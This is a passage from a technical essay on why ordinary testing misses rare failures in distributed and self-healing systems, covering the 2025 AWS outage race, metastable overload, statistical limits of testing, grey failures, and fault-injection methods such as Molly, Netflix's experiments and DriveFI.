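The third condition would have been the easiest to test, because it doesn't depend on timing. A tester could have deleted the active plan and asked an Enactor to install another. Howard thinks the system would have recovered very quickly without this fault, so the test might have prevented most of the outage. But testers might not have thought of this test, because the system should never delete the active plan.

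The second condition is much harder to produce by repetition. Howard warns that engineers could run a test of this code a million times without seeing the order of events that causes the failure. Even if a test failed once, a busy engineer might run it again, see it pass and blame the test environment.

Software that tries events in different orders can find the race easily. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, used Amazon's published summary to build a simplified model with one Planner and two Enactors. The search reported the error after storing only 23,201 states. In the sequence it found, the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and starts deleting old plans, the slower one makes plan 3 active, and the faster one then deletes plan 3.

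Whether a model reveals the error depends on how finely it divides the work. In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), an early version treated everything an Enactor does with a plan as a single uninterruptible step, and the error could not occur. It appeared once the model had separate steps for receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Both models were built after the outage by people who knew which race they were looking for. They show that such a search takes little effort once someone has chosen the right steps, but not that engineers would have chosen them before the outage.

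Multiplying the probabilities of the separate conditions would probably underestimate how likely the coincidence was. Enactors applying new plans hold locks that delay a slower Enactor, and they make the slower Enactor's plan more outdated. The first two conditions therefore tend to occur together, unlike the independent coincidences in the earlier calculations.

### Why overload can outlast its cause

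The EC2 management program stayed overloaded for nearly two hours after DynamoDB had recovered. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this kind of failure. In a metastable failure, a temporary problem, called the trigger, overloads a system, and the system's own response keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. The most familiar form is the retry storm, in which programs that get no timely answer repeat their requests, adding to the load that delayed the answers.

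*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines how metastable failures start and how common they are. It gives a simple example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Another program temporarily reduces the service's capacity to 600. Requests start to time out, clients send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the capacity returns to 1,000, the service is still overloaded.

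Whether a system can get into this state depends on how far the load can grow and how far the capacity can shrink through the system's own responses. Huang and colleagues show that it will always recover if its normal load is below

normal capacity / (*w*_L × *w*_C),

where *w*_L is the largest factor by which these responses can multiply the load and *w*_C is the largest factor by which they can divide the capacity. If retries can at most double the load and nothing reduces the capacity further, the limit in the example is 1,000/2 = 500 requests per second. At 700, the service works well but is vulnerable.

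Operators often accept this vulnerability because it saves money. A database that can answer 300 requests per second can support a service that receives 3,000 if a cache, which keeps copies of popular data, answers 90% of them. But if the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

How easily a vulnerable system fails can depend on small details of the trigger. Huang and colleagues ran a database with three replicas at about 6,200 requests per second. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then briefly took processing power away from the main replica:

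| Processing power removed | Duration | Requests per second | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that did not recover, clients made up to 20,000 attempts per second, of which only about 600 succeeded. A tester who tried only the first two settings would have concluded that the database copes well with a slow replica. The table reports one run per setting, so the exact boundary may vary between runs, but the outcomes differ greatly.

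Queue length can also affect whether a server recovers from overload. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that can handle 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Clients time out after five seconds and retry up to five times. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests per second, the server recovered if its queue could hold 35 requests but not if it could hold 150. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so the server spends its time on requests whose senders have already given up. A full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds, so although the server rejects more requests during the surge, it can answer those it accepts in time.

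*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that overload is only a symptom. The paper gives each component a number that measures its distance from a good state, which the component's own actions never increase. For a server, this could be the number of waiting requests beyond what it can serve in the next step. A metastable fault is a loop in which each component's attempts to recover can raise the next component's number or keep it from falling. In a retry storm, clients' retries lengthen the server's queue, and the server wastes effort on repeats of requests it has already answered, so the clients' other requests keep waiting.

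Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of their model, a metastable failure always requires such a loop. The loop does not always cause a failure, because the outcome also depends on the order in which components do their work. If the server answers original requests before repeated ones, clients soon have less reason to retry and the storm ends. The definition also covers failures without the usual signs of overload, such as an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

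The lease problem in EC2 fits the overload definition well. Its trigger had gone, but each failed renewal created more work, and the program recovered only after engineers reduced the load and cleared the queues. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) found that reducing the load also worked for a simulated server that handles 10 requests per second. At its normal rate of 9.5 requests per second, the server was still overloaded ten minutes after a surge had ended, but it recovered quickly when they cut the rate to 8.

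It is less clear whether the health-check problem was metastable. Switching servers in and out of service did add load, but the network settings were still arriving late when engineers intervened. We can't tell whether the switching would have continued once the settings arrived on time.

To find out how common metastable failures are, Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports. They identified 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the decade before the study were metastable. Where the reports gave a duration, the incidents most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest lasted more than three days.

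Engineers' mistakes and undetected software faults made up about 45% of the triggers, and about 35% of the incidents involved a surge in load. About 45% of the incidents had more than one trigger, which is consistent with the view that severe failures happen when several problems coincide. Retries kept the system overloaded in more than half of the incidents. The Twitter incident was triggered by a test in which engineers put a core service under peak load on a busy day. They reduced the load, but the service did not recover until they restarted it much later.

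The survey covers only incidents serious enough for a company to explain in public. AWS, for example, promises a public summary only for events with broad and significant effects on customers. The figures therefore show that metastable failures account for a considerable share of the worst outages, but not how often they occur overall. Many reports lacked detail, so the researchers had to use their judgement. They report that engineers deliberately reduced the load in more than 55% of the cases, but the researchers also used this remedy as one of the signs for deciding which incidents to count.

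## Why does ordinary testing miss these failures?

Besides component tests and load tests, most teams use fixed scenario suites, which replay the same situations after every change, and average scores, which summarise how well the system did over a sample of runs. These methods find common faults well, but they can miss a critical failure because it rarely happens during testing. They can also miss it because of how testers set up their runs and judge the results, in which case more hours of the same testing won't help much.

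An average score can even hide a critical failure that did occur. If a good run scores 100 and a failed run scores 0, one failure in 10,000 runs lowers the average to 99.99.

### What a failure-free test can show

Suppose that a team tests the ambulance service, with its five independent replicas, for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The service loses its majority once in 35,600 hours on average, so the chance that the team sees this happen is

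1 − exp(−1,000/35,600), or about 3%.

The service will almost certainly pass the test, but a much less reliable one might pass too. If 5% of crashes came from a shared cause that takes down every replica, the service would stop about once every 1,900 hours and still have a 59% chance of completing the test without an outage.

To find out how long the test should be, suppose failures occur at a constant rate λ. The chance of seeing none in *t* hours is exp(−λ*t*), which falls to 5% when λ*t* is about 3. So after *t* hours without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 3/*t*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that the ambulance service stops no more than once in 35,600 hours, the team needs three times as many failure-free hours, about 107,000, or twelve years.

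A service that only just meets this target would probably not pass, because it would stop three times on average during those twelve years and have only a 1 in 20 chance of not stopping at all. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate about 28 times lower than the target rate.

Running 100 copies at once would shorten the test to about six weeks. This is practical if the software is easy to copy and the copies run under the same variety of conditions as they would in service.

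### The error of a Monte Carlo estimate

Seeing one failure shows that it can happen, but gives only a rough idea of how often. In Monte Carlo testing, the team runs the system *N* times on randomly drawn conditions and counts the failures. If each run fails with a small probability *p*, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of *p*, is about

1/√(*Np*).

Since *Np* is the expected number of failures, the precision depends on how many failures the team sees, however many runs that takes. A hundred failures give an error of about 10%, and 10,000 reduce it to 1%.

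| Chance of failure per run | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Runs for a 10% error | Time for a 10% error at 1,000 runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | Under 2 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million | 28 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion | 3 years |

A simple model of the ambulance service can run this fast, so plain Monte Carlo is often good enough for it. A realistic simulation of a warehouse robot, including its cameras and the people around it, might take a minute per run. At that speed, estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million failure with a 10% error would take 190 years of computing.

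### Very high reliability is beyond testing alone

Some systems have to be far more reliable than the ambulance service. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes a requirement for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

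In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate reliability at this level. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once, which nobody could afford for an aircraft, would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

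Testers normally fix each fault they find, but reaching the required reliability this way can take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the data of an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

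According to Littlewood and Strigini, the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In a command-and-control system they analysed, the estimated time between failures grew by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

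In a redundant system, testing each version of a program separately and multiplying the failure rates works only if the versions fail independently, and testing cannot establish that either. Suppose three versions vote on every answer and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, two should fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. If two actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would still have a better than 90% chance of producing no joint failure. A team that took this result as proof of independence would believe the system was over 300 times as reliable as it is.

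Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, Littlewood and Strigini suggest, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail.

Another way to see the limit is to ask what someone should believe after watching a system work. In Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, an observer who starts with no opinion about the system and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing should give it a chance of

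*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

of running for another *t* hours. That is an even chance of lasting as long again. After 1,000 failure-free hours of the ambulance service, this observer would give it a 10% chance of a full year without an outage. The true chance is 78%, but anyone who believes that must have reasons from outside the test, such as knowledge of the design or experience with similar systems.

The limit these arguments set varies between systems. A flight controller that processes ten inputs a second has far more chances to fail than a system that receives one input a day. For the slower system, Butler and Finelli calculate that testers who could check each input in a tenth of a second would need only about 1.3 years to see a failure at the same required level of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers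 can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

Almost two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they ever proposed a fixed numerical limit. They accept that faster and cheaper computers now allow much longer simulated tests. But they say that as the number of runs grows, the main doubt becomes whether testers can trust the test equipment and the test oracle, the rule that decides whether a run passed.

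### A run saved at the last moment counts as a pass

The simplest oracle checks only the outcome, which for the ambulance service is whether every caller received the right answer in time. In a 1,000-hour test, the service drops to three working replicas about twice on average, and one more crash at that point would stop it. Callers notice nothing, so the run passes just as it would if no replica had crashed.

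These narrow escapes are about 68 times as common as outages, so a team that discards them loses most of the evidence it could collect in a reasonable time.

An oracle can also pass a run that failed. In 911 experiments reported in *How Bad Can a Bug Get?*, Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2019) inserted bugs into OpenStack, software that companies use to run their own clouds. They copied the types of mistake most common in OpenStack's past critical bugs. In 55.8% of cases, OpenStack carried on after the failure and left something in the wrong state, such as a virtual server that never became active. The user never received an error message in nearly a third of those cases, and in the rest the message came more than two minutes late on average.

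In 8.5% of cases, the logs contained no sign of the failure either. Cotroneo and colleagues detected such failures through their own checks, such as trying to log in to the new virtual servers. An oracle that relied on error messages and logs would have passed many of these runs.

### Tests rarely reach recovery code and usually start clean

During the 1,000-hour test, the ambulance service's agents make about 50 repairs. Only about two begin while another replica is already down, and there is a 3% chance that any begins with two others down. The test therefore includes almost none of the repairs that matter most. A restart that works well when only one replica is down may fail when several replicas are trying to copy data from the same healthy one.

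A recovery test may succeed without including the condition that would make recovery fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a recovery procedure that passes its test but depends on login credentials. An attacker who stole those credentials could also destroy the means of recovery.

Tests also tend to begin with a freshly started system, because a known starting point makes results easier to compare. But starting fresh removes whatever had been building up. If the team splits its 1,000 hours into 1,000 one-hour runs, each starting with five healthy replicas, the chance of seeing an outage falls from about 3% to about 0.5%, because all three crashes would have to happen within the same hour.

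Testing can miss latent faults in the same way. In the warehouse robot example, one electrical fault had disabled all three protective layers on 1 demand in 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 trials with a dummy should almost certainly reveal this. But if the team runs them all in one week on a newly serviced robot, the fault will probably be absent throughout. The trials would need to include many robots in the condition they are in after months of work.

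The OpenStack experiments show how persistent such after-effects can be. Cotroneo and colleagues ran each workload twice, once with the inserted bug active and once with it off. In 7.5% of cases, OpenStack still failed in the second round, even though they had replaced the virtual servers and other resources from the first. The failures stopped only after a full restart and the restoration of the database from a backup. A tester who reinstalled OpenStack before every run would have missed these second-round failures.

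Test systems are also usually smaller than real ones. A test with ten servers would not have produced the backlog of lease renewals that overwhelmed EC2's management program in October 2025.

### When the health check and the users disagree

Self-healing depends on detecting a fault, and some faults affect users without affecting the detector. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, call this "differential observability" and argue that it is a key feature of grey failures. In their experience at Microsoft, major breakdowns of cloud services tended to come from these subtle faults more than from clean crashes. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) lists random network packet loss, unreliable disk access and programs that slowly use up memory as typical examples.

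Suppose an agent in the ambulance service checks its replica by sending it a tiny message every 30 seconds. A faulty network card drops most large messages but lets small ones through. The replica answers every check promptly, so the agent never restarts it, but hardly any real requests reach it. This is as bad for the service as if the agent had stopped doing repairs, which would cause an outage about every five weeks.

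A team that passes a run when all the health checks are green will miss this fault for the same reason the agent does. More sensitive checks may catch it, but they also raise more false alarms, and each false alarm can lead an agent to restart a healthy replica. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026), which describes the company's automatic checks on new software versions, reports that it is hard to separate real faults from noise without missing any, and to keep the checks accurate as the services change.

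Some evidence suggests that operators and users notice different failures. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compared companies' own incident reports with users' complaints to an outage-tracking site. Complaints coincided with four of GitHub's five major incidents, but only two of AWS's four. The sample is tiny, and users may not have needed the affected services at the time. Li and Huang (2024), in a talk also called *Gray Failure*, still blamed subtle faults for the major breakdowns of cloud services. *MeshHeal* (2026) extends the term "gray failure" to language-model agents that still reply in the correct format but have become worse at their tasks.

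### The curse of rarity

Training agents in simulation does not by itself overcome the shortage of failures, because agents need examples of rare dangers to learn how to handle them. Liu and Feng (2022) explain in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* why ordinary training provides too few of these examples.

A neural network learns through many small corrections to its parameters. After each batch of simulated runs, the training program averages the corrections computed from the individual runs. This average estimates the gradient, the direction of change that improves performance fastest. Suppose only a small fraction ρ of the runs contains any information about the failure. The corrections from the other runs cancel out over many batches, but not exactly in any one batch, and what remains can drown out the few useful corrections.

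Liu and Feng prove that these uninformative runs make the variance of the estimate at least 1/ρ times as large as it would be if the program counted their corrections as zero. If one run in a million is informative, the program needs at least a million times as many runs to get an equally precise estimate. The proof assumes that corrections are, on average, about as large in uninformative runs as in informative ones, which Liu and Feng consider plausible particularly at the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random.

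The rarity of failures is a separate problem from the size of the joint state-action space. Neural networks have learned to play Go better than people, even though the game has more positions than any computer could list. Every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so every game provides some information. Most hours of driving, however, end without incident under either of two similar policies, so they provide little information about which is safer. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in 100 million miles, so by the rule of three an automated car would have to drive 300 million miles without one to show that it was at least as safe.

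Training only on crashes would not solve the problem, because the network also needs examples of successful avoidance. Liu and Feng therefore count near misses as informative. They add that much of a crash trajectory may be uninformative, since nothing dangerous happens until shortly before the end. Later work on dense reinforcement learning builds on this idea by training only on the critical moments.

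### Many catastrophic failures had simple causes

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, provide good evidence that many severe failures escape testing even though they are not hard to reach. They studied 198 serious failures reported by users of five widely used systems that store or process data on many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They chose the failures at random from the systems' public bug databases and reproduced 73 of them.

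In 48 cases the failure was catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access to the system or their data. These systems were supposed to survive the loss of individual machines, and their developers had already used component tests, random error injection and tools that scan code for bugs. In 92% of the catastrophic cases, the software detected and reported a non-fatal error, but the code for handling it was wrong. Among the other failures, only 25% involved faulty error handling.

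| What was wrong | Share of the 48 catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The code ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The code shut down the whole system over too broad a class of errors | 8% |
| The developers had left a note such as "TODO" where the code should have been | 2% |
| The code was wrong in a way that any test that ran it would have exposed | 23% |
| The developers had not anticipated the situation | 34% |
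| Error handling was not at fault | 8% |

Yuan and colleagues think simple tests or code reviews would have caught the failures in the first four rows, which add up to 58%. One of the error handlers marked "TODO" brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In HBase, a developer left an error unhandled and commented that it would never happen, although it could.

To see how common such mistakes are, the researchers wrote a program, Aspirator, that looks for the patterns in the first three rows. It found 121 new bugs and 379 examples of bad practice in nine systems, along with 115 false alarms. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 problems the team reported. Aspirator also found five empty error handlers in its own code.

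The events that lead to such code may be very rare, but a tester can trigger the error directly and see what the code does, just as someone can shut down three replicas of the ambulance service. This usually doesn't require a large test system, since 98% of the failures in the study could occur on three machines or fewer. Also, 74% of the failures were certain to occur once the right events had happened in the right order.

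Getting those events in the right order is harder. More than one event was necessary in 77% of the failures, and in most of these the order mattered. Also, 38% of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend starting from the error-handling code and working backwards to a test that runs it, because they doubt that injecting errors into normal runs will do so.

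The AWS outage had two causes. A simple test could have exposed the Enactors' failure to handle a missing plan, but not the race that deleted the plan.

The 58% figure is based on only 48 catastrophic failures, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 72%. The study also counts distinct bugs, not how often each one causes an outage. It includes only failures that users reported and developers understood well enough to fix. A clear error message makes a failure easier to notice, report and fix, and 76% of the failures produced one. Grey failures are therefore probably underrepresented, and failures that had not yet happened are absent.

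The five systems also consist of conventional code, in which a tester can find and run each error handler, whereas a policy learned by a neural network has no such handlers. Two robots can also block each other's way without either program reporting an error.

Even in conventional code, about a third of the catastrophic failures involved situations the developers had not foreseen. In one, a single HDFS user's computer had faulty memory, so almost every block of data it read appeared to be damaged. The computer reported the damage to the system, which marked every copy of those blocks as corrupt without checking them. All users lost the data, although the copies were intact. Yuan and colleagues say their study offers no constructive advice on finding such bugs.

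## What does deliberately injecting faults reveal?

In fault injection, engineers cause a fault on purpose and watch how the system responds. The HDFS failure that began with one computer's faulty memory would have been easy to reproduce this way if someone had thought to corrupt the data that computer read. Testers don't have to wait for rare faults to occur, but they still have to choose which faults to cause, in which combination and when.

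### How an injection experiment works

A test of the ambulance service might go like this:

1. The tester states the expected service. For example, every caller gets the right answer within two seconds as long as three replicas are working.
2. The tester chooses a fault, a place and a moment, such as a crash of replica 3 while replica 1 is copying data after a restart.
3. The system runs without the fault, and the tester records what it does.
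4. The system runs again under the same conditions, and the tester injects the fault.
5. The tester checks both the answers that callers receive and the recovery, including how long it takes until all five replicas can vote again.
6. The tester compares the two runs.

The fifth step has two parts because a run can give every caller the right answer and still end with a repair agent that no longer works. Testers often compare traces, which are detailed records of a program's steps. Winter, Chan and colleagues, in *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs*, describe comparing traces as a way to find out how an injected error affects a program. When several agents run at once, even two fault-free runs may differ, so it helps to record several fault-free runs to learn what variation is normal.

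### Experiments on live systems

Some companies inject faults into systems that are serving real customers, a practice they call chaos engineering. Netflix did all its failure testing on live traffic because it had no test system as large as its live one (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016, *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*).

Live tests also let the team detect failures more reliably, because it could use reports from customers' own devices. Netflix's servers sometimes returned a success code when the customer saw an error. The team counted a bug as found only if more than 75% of the affected requests in an experiment failed, which filtered out unrelated errors. Some injected faults also disabled the error reports, so the team treated missing reports as failures.

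Netflix limited the possible extent of the damage, which engineers call the "blast radius", by attaching faults to a small fraction of requests and leaving the servers running for everyone else.

How much harm is acceptable depends on the service. If the operator of the ambulance service crashed one replica every week, starting only when all five were healthy, about one drill in 1,700 would turn into an outage because two more replicas crashed before the repairs finished. The drills would add about one outage every 33 years to the one the service already has every four years, which may be acceptable if they find faults early.

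If the operator crashes two replicas at once, however, about one drill in 68 causes an outage, which would stop the service about once a year. The operator should therefore run that experiment on a copy of the service, with simulated calls. Damage can also continue after the injection stops. At Twitter, a load test left a core service overloaded until engineers restarted it.

### Forty places to inject a fault

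Suppose that a system has 40 places where a tester can inject a fault, and that each test takes a minute. Testing every place once takes 40 minutes. There are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs and 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 triples, which would take 13 hours and a week. These numbers leave out timing. If each fault can start at any of ten moments, they grow much faster:

| Faults in one test | Combinations of places | Combinations of places and moments | Time at one minute per test |
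|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 400 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 780 | 78,000 | 54 days |
| 3 | 9,880 | 9,880,000 | 19 years |

Large services have more than 40 such places. *Monkeys in Lab Coats*, a conference talk by Alvaro and Andrus about the Netflix work, gives the example of a computation involving 100 services. There are nearly 4 million ways to disable four of them and 16 billion ways to disable seven.

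According to Alvaro and colleagues, testers had dealt with this either by choosing faults at random or by following the hunches of engineers who knew the system. Random choice is simple, but it would take about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of hitting one particular triple out of 9,880. Engineers can find unlikely but severe combinations much sooner by following their hunches, though every component needs its own expert.

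### Working backwards from a success

Many of these combinations cannot cause a failure, because the system still has another way to produce the right result. Lineage-driven fault injection uses this fact to decide which combinations to test. *Data-centric Programming for Distributed Systems* (Alvaro, 2015) describes the method, which starts with a successful run and works out what would have had to go wrong to prevent the success. A result's "lineage" is the chain of data and steps that produced it.

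In an example from Alvaro and Andrus, a client tries to store a record safely by sending it to replicas A and B, then sending it to both again in case the first message was lost. The write succeeds if at least one replica ends up with the record. In a run without faults, it succeeds in four ways at once, because each replica receives the record from both broadcasts.

A crash of A breaks both of the paths through A, and the loss of the first broadcast breaks both of the paths that use it. Let *A* and *B* stand for "this replica crashes", and *M*₁ and *M*₂ for "this broadcast is lost". To make the write fail, the faults have to break every path:

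(*A* or *M*₁) and (*A* or *M*₂) and (*B* or *M*₁) and (*B* or *M*₂).

No single fault satisfies this formula. Of the six possible pairs, only two do:

| Faults | Path that still works | Worth injecting? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B crash | None | Yes |
| Both broadcasts are lost | None | Yes |
| A crashes, first broadcast is lost | Second broadcast to B | No |
| A crashes, second broadcast is lost | First broadcast to B | No |
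| B crashes, first broadcast is lost | Second broadcast to A | No |
| B crashes, second broadcast is lost | First broadcast to A | No |

Any larger set of faults that breaks every path contains one of these two pairs. The tester can therefore skip the four single faults and the other four pairs. In a real system the formula is too long to solve by hand, so the method uses a SAT solver, a program that finds solutions to such formulas.

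The tester then injects one of the pairs, say the loss of both broadcasts. If the record is missing afterwards, the tester has found a bug. But the client may detect that neither replica has confirmed the write and send a third broadcast. This path did not appear in the first run because the client did not need it. The method adds it to the formula, and losing the first two broadcasts is then worth testing only together with losing the third. Each experiment either finds a bug or rules out further combinations.

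The search needs limits, because any system fails if the network loses every message forever. Alvaro's prototype, Molly, stops dropping messages at a set time so that the program has a chance to recover. The tester also sets how many machines may crash. If the system is designed to survive only one crash, a failure caused by losing both A and B doesn't count as a bug.

Molly found critical bugs in 7 of 14 fault-tolerant programs, often in a tenth of the runs that random injection needed. For the other 7, it showed that no combination of faults within the limits would break the stated requirements.

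One of the bugs was in Kafka, a widely used system for passing messages between programs. Kafka kept copies of each message on several machines, and a separate service listed the machines whose copies were up to date. One machine, the leader, confirmed a write once every machine on the list had stored it. When a network fault cut off the other two machines, the service removed them from the list. The leader was then the only machine listed, so it confirmed a write that only it had stored, and then crashed. The write was lost, although Kafka should have survived the crash of one machine out of three. An engineer, Kyle Kingsbury, had already found this bug through experience and intuition, and Molly found it by analysing a model of Kafka's replication.

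Molly's guarantee covers only runs in which messages arrive in a fixed order and crashed machines stay down. Molly would therefore miss a race like the one in AWS's DNS automation, and it cannot test much of what a self-healing system does.

### Two hundred experiments at Netflix

Molly requires programs to be written in a special language, which was not feasible for Netflix's many services. Alvaro and colleagues instead used call graphs, which record the services involved in answering a request. A single call graph doesn't show redundancy, because a fallback appears only after the service it replaces has failed. The system therefore had to discover fallbacks through its own experiments.

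The team tried this on the request that starts the Netflix application and loads a customer's first list of videos. In one experiment, the system disabled the cache that normally supplies the list. Customers saw no error, because another service put the list together from several sources. The system added those sources to its model and never again disabled the cache without also disabling part of the fallback.

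After just under 200 experiments, no untested combination of faults in the model could break every known path. By then the team had found 11 new critical failures that could keep customers from watching videos, and several of these failures required more than one fault.

Alvaro and colleagues compare the 200 experiments with the roughly 2^100 possible sets of faults. Nobody would try to test all of those, so a comparison with 200 randomly chosen experiments would better show how much the method helps. The model was also coarse, since it recorded which services took part but not what data they exchanged. It gave equal priority to every set of faults that broke all paths, however unlikely. The team hoped to use records of past failures to test the most likely sets first.

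### A single storage fault can defeat three copies

A single fault is sometimes enough to cause a failure. In *Redundancy Does Not Imply Fault Tolerance*, Ganesan, Alagappan and colleagues (2017) injected one storage fault at a time into eight widely used systems that keep several copies of their data: Redis, ZooKeeper, Cassandra, Kafka, RethinkDB, MongoDB, LogCabin and CockroachDB. Each system ran at its safest settings on three machines, each holding a copy of the data.

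The researchers put their own software between each system and its disk. In each run, the system read or updated a single record while the software either damaged one block of data on one machine or reported an error when the system tried to read or write that block. The researchers expected the system to stay available, to avoid losing stored data or silently returning damaged data, and to complete the request after retries. These expectations were modest, since two good copies of the data remained.

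Most of the systems failed at least one of these expectations for some fault. The most common reaction was for the affected machine to crash instead of fetching a good copy from another machine. Users often noticed nothing, but the system then ran with less redundancy until somebody intervened.

In other cases, the damage spread through the very mechanisms that keep the copies identical. Redis had no checksum, a number that reveals whether data has changed, for the user data in its main log. If the leader's log was damaged, the other machines copied the damage when they synchronised with it. In Cassandra, the outcome depended on the content of the damaged block. When copies disagree and have the same timestamp, Cassandra keeps the value that comes last in alphabetical order. If the block contained zeros, the good value won and Cassandra repaired the damaged copy. If it contained random characters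 that happened to sort after the good value, Cassandra returned them to the user and overwrote the good copies. (This happened with compression turned off, because Cassandra only checks user data for damage when compression is on.)

ZooKeeper, which other systems use to coordinate their work, had a grey failure. When the leader could not write to its log, it shut down the part that processes updates but not the part that communicates with the other machines. The other machines therefore treated it as healthy and did not elect a new leader, so ZooKeeper stopped accepting updates indefinitely. ZooKeeper handled some other faults well. If only the end of a machine's log was damaged, that machine did not become leader and later restored the missing data from the leader.

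Small faults could also do more harm than large ones. When the researchers overwrote a whole block of control data in Redis, the leader crashed, which made the problem visible. When they flipped a single bit in the number that identifies a database, Redis applied all later operations in the log to the wrong database, so data silently disappeared from one database and turned up in another. A tester who had corrupted only whole blocks would have missed this failure.

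The faults are realistic. Ganesan and colleagues cite a study of 1.53 million disk drives that found more than 400,000 corrupted blocks in 41 months. Their experiments show that certain faults lead to data loss, but don't measure how often this happens to users. The versions they tested are about ten years old, and the developers of five systems acknowledged the problems, so some of these bugs may be gone. The researchers think fixing many of them required design changes.

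### Choosing the moment in a self-driving car

A fault in a moving machine may be harmless at one moment and deadly a second later. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes DriveFI, a tool that looks for the dangerous moments. The researchers tested it in simulation on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu.

DriveFI measures safety by comparing two distances: how far the car can travel before it hits something, *d*_safe, and how far it needs to stop, *d*_stop. The difference,

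δ = *d*_safe − *d*_stop,

is the car's safety margin. A fault is critical if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it. In one example, a car on a motorway has a margin of 20 metres until another car moves into its lane and reduces this to 2 metres. If a fault raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, the car can no longer avoid a crash.

To find such moments, DriveFI records a fault-free drive. For each moment in the recording, it predicts how each of 41 types of fault would have changed the car's speed and direction one step later. It makes these predictions with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the parts of the driving software influence each other, which the researchers had trained on drives with and without random faults. From the predicted speed and direction, DriveFI calculates the new stopping distance and the margin. It then runs full simulations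 of only the faults it predicts to be critical.

Baidu's software drove three scenarios of 2,400 moments each, with 98,400 possible faults per scenario. Simulating all the faults for one scenario would have taken 615 days. DriveFI picked out 561 critical faults across the three scenarios in less than four hours. Simulating those took another 54 hours, and 460 (82%) led to a collision or to the car leaving its lane. These 460 were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 moments, such as when the software first detected a pedestrian or when the car began to brake. In contrast, 5,000 random experiments over several weeks produced no such hazard.

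That contrast somewhat overstates DriveFI's advantage. A random draw of 5,000 faults from the same list should have included about eight of the 460. But the random experiments included 2,400 errors in the graphics processor under NVIDIA's software, a different kind of fault that mostly had no effect on the driving. Jha and colleagues simulated only the faults that DriveFI had selected, so the 82% measures how often its warnings were right but not how many critical faults it missed.

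DriveFI is an early example of targeted injection. It makes all its predictions before the first targeted test, whereas later tools also learn from each test. One of them, Anduril (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), starts with a failure that has already happened in a live system. It analyses the code for possible causes, then uses feedback from each run to search for the fault and timing that reproduce the failure. Other researchers train adversaries that learn when to disable agents.

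### Faults should also strike during recovery

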